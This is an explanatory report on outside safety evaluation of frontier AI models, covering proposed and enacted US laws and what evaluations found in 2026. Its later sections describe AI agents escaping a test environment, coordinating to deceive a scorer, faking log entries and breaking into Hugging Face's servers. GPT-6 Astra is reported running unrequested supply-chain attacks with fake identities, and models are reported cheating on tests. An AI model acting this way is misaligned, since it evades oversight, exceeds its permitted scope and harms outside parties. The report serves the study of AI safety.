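Testing just before release makes sense if the main danger is to customers or comes from them. Car makers run crash tests before they sell a car because a car in the factory does not endanger drivers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that an unreleased AI model can already be dangerous, because it could sabotage research inside the company, criminals or foreign governments could steal it, and employees could misuse it in secret.

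A developer can end customers' misuse of a released model by taking it offline, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights. METR therefore compared AI with dangerous germs and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

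Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) took the opposite view, arguing that companies should develop models as fast as they like but face stricter checks before offering them to the public. It compared this to medicine, where laboratories continually develop new compounds, including dangerous ones, but must test a drug for safety before pharmacies can sell it.

The disagreement depends on whether a company can contain a model it has not released. A compound cannot leave a locked laboratory on its own, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside an internal test. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a better comparison, because they need strict safety measures even if they never sell anything. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something "much smarter than you".

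METR therefore proposed that developers forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and test it for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. It said they should secure the weights they already have before building more powerful models, and monitor how staff and AI agents use models inside the company. It also wanted companies to publish their safety policies and protect whistleblowers, so that outsiders would learn if a company broke its own rules.

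METR still thought release tests were probably necessary. Millions of people may gain access to a model on the day of its release, including some who want to use it for crime, and the safeguards meant to stop them need testing in the form customers will use. METR objected that developers and evaluators had concentrated on release and neglected the months before it.

Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals of September 2026 come closest to answering this objection, because they extend outside checks to training. Brundage and colleagues would also have a major training run or a serious incident trigger a new review. Extending checks to training reduces delay but makes the problem of leaks worse, because evaluators who stay for months see more secrets than those who test a model for a week.

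## The case for requiring evaluation by law

Outside evaluators can examine an unreleased model only with the developer's consent and on its terms. Supporters of a legal requirement see this as the main weakness of voluntary evaluation, because the developer can narrow the work or end it. OpenAI gave SecureBio less time with GPT-6 Astra than it had agreed to and, according to Apollo, limited the scope of Apollo's work. It could also block METR's conclusions if they relied on unpublished information. No law entitled these evaluators to better terms, and a developer need not invite back an evaluator that protests.

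A developer can also refuse outside evaluation altogether, though in theory customers would then suspect that it had something to hide. Meta and xAI have nevertheless published very little about outside testing, and no American law has required more of them.

A law could set an evaluator's access and deadlines in advance. It would also bind rivals in the same country, so a company would not fall behind them by hosting evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would rather build up a field of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, than have governments do all the checking, because governments may lack the expertise, staff and flexibility.

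### Amodei's proposal for aviation-style testing

Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing in June 2026, three months before he promised to admit embedded evaluators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained why Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but it was less clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic's position was less consistent than this suggests, since in 2023 it had asked the US government to eventually require outside testing.

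By 2026 Amodei thought the danger was clear enough to regulate. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier models could threaten computer security. He thought biological risks might follow soon. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay, under which a qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks:

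- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three

Amodei wanted the government to be able to block, deter or reverse a model's release if the tests pointed to unacceptable risks. He based this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. He limited the power to the four risks and asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. He added that much stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

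The aviation comparison is a good argument for giving a regulator the power to stop a release. It is less helpful for deciding when the regulator should act. An aircraft on the ground endangers few people, but an AI model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The government also could not reverse a model's release once people had downloaded its weights.

### How a licensed evaluator would work

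Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published a plan in June 2025 for what it calls independent verification organisations. According to CNBC, the government would license these private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom then helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

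The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups. Larger developers also have all the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer | Threshold | Duty concerning outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish how far third parties took part in assessing each new model |
| Large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework |
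| Very large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an IVO to judge continuously whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it perfectly. The IVO has to decide whether the framework itself is adequate.

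The licensing system would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies for a licence. It describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that developers correct problems, and how well qualified its staff are.
2. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, decides whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry and whether its plan is adequate. Panels of experts can advise on the decision.
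3. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO. The IVO may give specialised work to subcontractors but remains responsible for it.
4. The developer provides the unredacted records, systems and staff that the IVO reasonably needs. It may impose security rules to protect its secrets, and the IVO must report any important limit on its work.
5. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
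6. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the corrections are adequate.
7. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. It also sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion.

If an IVO delivered a report on 1 March, the developer would have to reply by 15 March and the IVO to give its opinion by 22 March. The public would see the redacted report by 31 March, when officials would already have had the full version for a month. Under the voluntary system, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

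A developer that withheld access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A 30-day refusal could cost $30 million, or 0.3% of the minimum three-year AI budget for a company in the top group. A rich company might simply pay, although the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply.

These duties cover models that a company uses internally as well as those it releases. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model. OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. If the attack counted as a loss of control, this rule would have required a report by 23 July.

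The IVO could not stop a release itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

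This power is narrower than the one Amodei proposed. He would let the government block a model that presents unacceptable risks, while the bill requires a present or impending danger. Under the bill, a developer would not need an IVO's approval before releasing a model. The bill also sets no penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendations when the danger is less urgent, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

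The bill's central test is also hard to apply. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and could cause a $100 billion disaster. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If it is 1 in 10, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Current tests cannot measure such a probability precisely, so the result could depend on the IVO's judgement.

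### Laws, bills and the White House Accord

Illinois has the strictest of the American laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety of frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

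The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Lawmakers had amended it to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, The X Radio reported. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They check compliance, as do the annual audits in the FRONTIER Act.

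In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate evaluators but do not require any developer to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will recognise IVOs. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, a judge or jury can consider an IVO's audit, which may help the company but does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission for AI safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names Fathom as the bill's source.

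The other California law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice excuses a signatory from outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Because evaluators are scarce, a company that made little effort to find one could use this exemption.

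The one-page White House Accord makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to CNBC. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral commitment gives neither the government nor an evaluator a legal remedy if a company ignores the accord.

The table shows how much these measures differ.

| Measure and status | Who is covered | Who evaluates | When | What follows a bad result |
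|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice; companies choose whether to sign | Signatories (Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026) | Independent evaluators, if the company can find qualified ones | At least 20 business days for most model evaluations | The evaluator cannot block a release |
| California SB 813; signed 9 September 2026 | Evaluators that want state recognition | IVOs that the state recognises | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; no developer has to hire an IVO | A court may consider the audit |
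| California AB 1405; signed 9 September 2026 | AI auditors | Registered auditors | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | The law penalises auditors' misconduct, by removal from the register |
| Illinois SB 315; signed 6 July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Independent third party | Every year from 1 January 2028 | The law requires publication of results; the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation |
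| FRONTIER Act; in committee in September 2026 | Large and very large frontier developers | Independent auditor; also a licensed IVO for very large developers | Annual audit; IVO report at least every six months | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
| White House Accord; signed 29 September 2026 | Companies that signed | External auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | No deadline reported | No legal consequence |

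The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If passed, it would override part of what the states have done and stop them imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, transparency or incident reporting on catastrophic risks. The summary from Trahan's office lists the Illinois law and the earlier Californian and New York laws among the bill's targets. California's two new laws might survive because they place their duties on auditors and a state agency.

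The federal annual audits could start as late as a year after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the audits might not begin until mid-2028, six months later than the Illinois audits that the bill would displace.

### The case for leaving companies to police themselves

Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC reported that he was unwilling to hold back an industry that was driving the economy and the stock market. Critics told CNBC that relying on AI companies to police themselves was like relying on the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

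Speed is a better argument for the voluntary approach than trust is. Anthropic had METR staff working inside the company within five weeks of promising to admit evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. A developer would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, which could take another six months to report. Even if the first licence were issued as soon as the rules were ready, the first report could arrive two years after the bill became law.

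Voluntary evaluation may not last or stay as broad as it was at first, even if developers adopt it quickly. OpenAI's November pilot already offered less than Altman had promised in September. Voluntary work can still help prepare for a law. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that companies and evaluators would find it "really difficult" to settle terms on their own, but he thought the practice was worth developing while the government's role remained unclear.

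Some leading developers also support legal requirements. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that the company supported the act's IVO provision. OpenAI also endorsed California's two laws, but said it would prefer a federal requirement. A single federal system would clearly benefit the company by sparing it from dealing with several state ones.

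Governments also have options short of a general duty. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits from companies that want to sell AI to the government, particularly for health and defence. Insurers could have a similar effect by requiring an audit before they cover AI risks. Both would give companies a financial reason to accept evaluators, but a company could still decline and forgo the contract or the cover.

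### Whether licensed evaluators would become rubber stamps

Freedman fears that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for income will "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep those companies happy, so he wants the government to license evaluators. But a licence does not remove that pressure, because under the FRONTIER Act the developer still chooses its IVO, and an IVO known for being strict might find few clients.

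The bill tries to counter this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, which the developer failed to make. IVOs therefore have a strong reason to put the problems they find in writing.

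Fathom argues that revocation holds evaluators to account when their work "does not hold up in the field". But catastrophes are rare, and a careless IVO could work for years before one exposed it. The Under Secretary would have to find poor work earlier, by checking the evaluators' methods and repeating some of their assessments. The bill allows officials to order such repeats.

Victims of a disaster would have little power to punish a careless IVO. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a non-profit with a few dozen staff could hardly risk a claim for a billion-dollar disaster. But with this much protection, a careless IVO would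 risk little beyond losing its licence.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under standards the government approves. They also want waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms, because an auditor who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. California weakened a similar rule while drafting AB 1405. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bans seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is working on the audit.

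### The burden on smaller developers

Compliance costs small companies proportionately more than large ones, and a law that large companies helped shape could protect them from competition. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by exempting most companies from outside audits. Supporters quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, say the exemption lets smaller firms "spend their time building new technologies".

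Annual audits would be required only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, the simplest kind of audit would cost between 0.03% and 0.06% of that amount. Staff time would add to the cost, but a company of this size could afford it.

The thresholds may leave out too many companies. The Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, so if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

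Supporters of a federal law also complain about the cost of complying with different rules in every state. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman who backs the bill, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". So far only three states have such laws, and their definitions, duties and penalties are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has supported this convergence as a route to a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism". The main difference among the three laws is that Illinois requires audits. A company that already prepares documents for California and New York would not have to start again, but it would have to find an auditor and give it access.

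### Writing immature tests into law

A law that named particular tests would soon be out of date, and companies would have to keep paying for tests that were no longer very informative.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of tests to the IVOs. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because this lets evaluators change their methods as models and good practice change. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.

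This moves the difficulty to the licensing decision. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses have acceptable protection against catastrophe. Given how much evaluators doubt current methods, an honest official might find that no applicant qualifies, while a more lenient one would license evaluators whose methods cannot support the conclusions the law requires.

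If the Under Secretary refused every applicant for a licence, very large developers would never have to hire an IVO, because their deadline for doing so runs from the first licence. The annual compliance audits would still go ahead, because their deadline runs from the date the bill becomes law. These audits also depend less on the science of testing models, since an auditor can learn a good deal from a company's records and staff about whether it kept its promises.

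## What outside evaluations have found, missed and caused

Laws that require outside evaluation make sense only if outsiders find problems that developers miss. The clearest examples are security flaws and weak arguments in companies' own risk reports. Tests of what a model can do are harder to judge, because developers rarely publish what they knew beforehand and some results depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. Evaluators also make mistakes, some of which let models attack real people and organisations in 2026.

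### Findings from 2024 and 2025

UK AISI published its account of the joint US-UK test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The testers got past the model's safeguards with methods anyone could find online. Similar methods worked on other companies' models, so Anthropic probably learned little it did not expect. According to the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, the institutes acknowledged that they had limited time and resources, and the public was likely to find more ways past the safeguards. The group complained that a failed safety test does not force an AI company to improve its product.

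In 2025, after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the American institute CAISI found two security flaws in it that the company had missed. OpenAI said it fixed them. Security flaws suit outside testing because an attack either works or fails, and the developer can repeat it.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each using its own tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept false answers down but made the models less useful. Both companies were already selling these models, so the results could influence only later ones.

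### One model, three time horizons

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's choices. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate against task length and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The model cheated often, so METR had to decide how to count the tasks it passed by cheating. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under a treatment between the two.

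A simple example shows where such differences come from. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20:

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Left out | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| As success | 60 of 100 | 60% |

A gap of 20 percentage points in success rate becomes much larger when METR converts it into hours. Suppose the success rate falls by five points each time the length of a task doubles. A rule that raises the success rate by ten points at every length would then double the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, twice, making it four times longer. METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, so on these assumptions the choice of rule would have changed the success rate by about 23 points.

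The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. The lowest figure is the most useful to a customer who wants working software, because a model that cheats doesn't provide it. But that figure may understate dangerous abilities, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. The most important finding is that the model cheated too often for METR to measure its ability well, and quoting one of the three numbers alone leaves that out.

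Other evaluators have had the same problem. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. It also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the agent's measured ability, and even how fast AI appears to be improving. Two competent evaluators could therefore publish very different results for the same model without either making an error.

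### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it described the model as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope and drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But UK AISI tested Astra before its release and found a situation in which it behaved worse than its predecessor.

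AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security test and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for such attacks, and the targets were outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

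Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the older models never asked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

Both OpenAI's results and AISI's could be right. OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, while AISI used earlier incidents to build a test of one known kind of failure. AISI had also switched off the filters that should block such attacks in the public version. It said the main limitation was that Astra may have known it was in a simulation, though it thought Astra might try the same thing outside one. The test shows that OpenAI's reassuring average did not hold in a dangerous situation, but not how often customers would encounter the problem. AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

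In separate tests, AISI examined how well people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought. Astra could solve harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning, and it had more control over what it wrote. Both abilities could help a model hide what it was doing. OpenAI had found the same pattern in its own tests. AISI did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitoring in practice.

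AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, in December. It spent five months building the test, which simulates a fictional research company's network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate route for the attacker to discover.

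| Model | Completed runs that solved the test | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The formula that gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean report can also give the lowest success rate compatible with a perfect score. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the conditions of the test.

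The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. But AISI thought that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the models' results.

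OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber danger in its own framework, so AISI mostly confirmed what the company had declared. The result mattered more to potential victims, as the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their defences and treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Irregular's tests of the same model give a less extreme picture than Zero Energy, because they include many attacks that GPT-6 Astra could not carry out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 30% on medium challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

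### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports examined the company's reasoning, starting with a pilot report from October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its safety policy, and asked both an internal team and METR to review it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and which the company also applied to future models within a stated scope.

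METR reviewed the Claude Opus 4.6 report in two rounds, first a version dated 11 February 2026 and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve some parts.

METR found a more serious problem in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on survey answers to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from similar surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

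A company that watched only for full automation of research could miss a large increase in its speed. If AI did 80% of a research project almost instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the project would take about a fifth of the time, so research would go about five times faster.

METR found a weakness in Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic agreed to revise the report. METR then wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. It published both reviews on 8 May and said it would write another if the final version differed in ways that affected its opinion. But the reviews came about three months after the report, and neither they nor the report applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

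SecureBio piloted a review of an Anthropic risk report, focusing on biology. SecureBio described how an outside assessor could publish conclusions about the danger if the company shared the unpublished data behind its decision and answered follow-up questions. An assessor with that access could check the company's judgement without repeating every laboratory study, but would still depend on the company to share everything relevant.

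### The Hugging Face investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. They agreed terms with the company on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack, and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They answered seven questions about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked them to add the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

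The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

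Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they concluded from ExploitGym's published description that the scorer would read their records and reject improperly obtained flags. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and one gave out hundreds of assignments. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest.

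About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared, so nobody was enforcing the rule they were trying to get round.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did or refused to take part. No agent in the records tried to alert a person.

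The investigators drew attention to the impossible tasks and the shared software store. If the agents had mainly been trying to steal answers, OpenAI could have responded mainly by hiding them better. The investigators also found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. METR's pre-release evaluation had covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5%.

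#### Three visits and a growing set of records

The investigation grew from two days to six because the investigators noticed problems in the data and OpenAI agreed to let them return.

| Visit | Records of individual agents | What the visit added |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in | A first report, with questions about how OpenAI had chosen the records |
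| 5–6 August | The same 285 | More experiments, and a method for estimating when each action took place |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first | Nearly all the agents that had used the main message board |

The first selection was a sensible way to find attackers, but a search for signs of intrusion could miss agents that had used the message board for something else. Reuters reported that the researchers received the fuller set only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They used it to correct some of their mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

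Wijk and colleagues checked the final set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most individual records had small gaps, so the records captured only a little over 90% of that activity. A report written after the original two days would have rested on much weaker evidence.

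The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 of the records, an agent had faked an entry to make it look as if it had run a different command. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but might have missed more skilful fakes. Before OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, the agents had also gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered much, but could not rule it out.

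#### AI agents as investigators

Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Three people could not read more than a thousand of the records in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search them and summarise what they found. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

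The investigators caught several errors. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which could have made the attackers look more innocent than they were.

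Another problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They never caught it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also said they could not have done an investigation on this scale in the time without AI. Mother Jones concluded that the work was "not exactly a complete study" and quoted Greenblatt's admission that researchers lack good ways to understand and oversee many AI agents working together.

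The investigators directly checked the number of messages and the coverage of the records. The findings about the agents' motives are less certain, because the figure of 97 out of 100 came from an AI classification that the investigators did not have time to inspect closely.

#### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May or their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which the company had disclosed publicly. The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators could not question the unreleased model, which OpenAI had shut away after the attack, or search the company's systems themselves. They spoke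 in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The day before it agreed to these terms, METR had described what a full investigation would involve. According to The Decoder, investigators would look for the training runs that had encouraged the behaviour and check whether the developer's fixes would reliably remove the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months and require deep access. The six days at OpenAI were enough to give a good account of what the agents did, but not to establish why the models were inclined to do it.

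OpenAI had the right to remove any unpublished information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. According to a statement at the start of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

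OpenAI's comments influenced more than the handling of confidential details. They also led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

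This admission makes the report more credible in one way, since readers know what pressure the investigators felt. It also shows that a company can influence a report without forbidding anything. The factual findings, which OpenAI would have found hard to soften, are more trustworthy than the report's tone or its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

It is hard to tell how much of this was new to OpenAI, because its own staff were studying the attack at the same time. OpenAI based its own report partly on the investigation, and the investigators did not see that report before publication. Their questions clearly improved the evidence by leading OpenAI to assemble much fuller records.

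### Tests that reached real people and companies

Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to learn the most it can do. Without them, the model is more dangerous than the public version, so a mistake in the test can harm outsiders. Tests led to at least three such incidents in 2026.

| Targets | Who ran the test | How the models reached them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | They escaped from a closed environment | About 700 agents joined an attack that broke into the company's servers |
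| Three organisations, disclosed in July | Anthropic, using a third party's test environment | A mistake in the settings left the environment connected to the internet | Claude models gained unauthorised access to all three |
| Open-source software developers and others, July | UK AISI | AISI deliberately gave them internet access | 19 unauthorised actions, with no real harm found |

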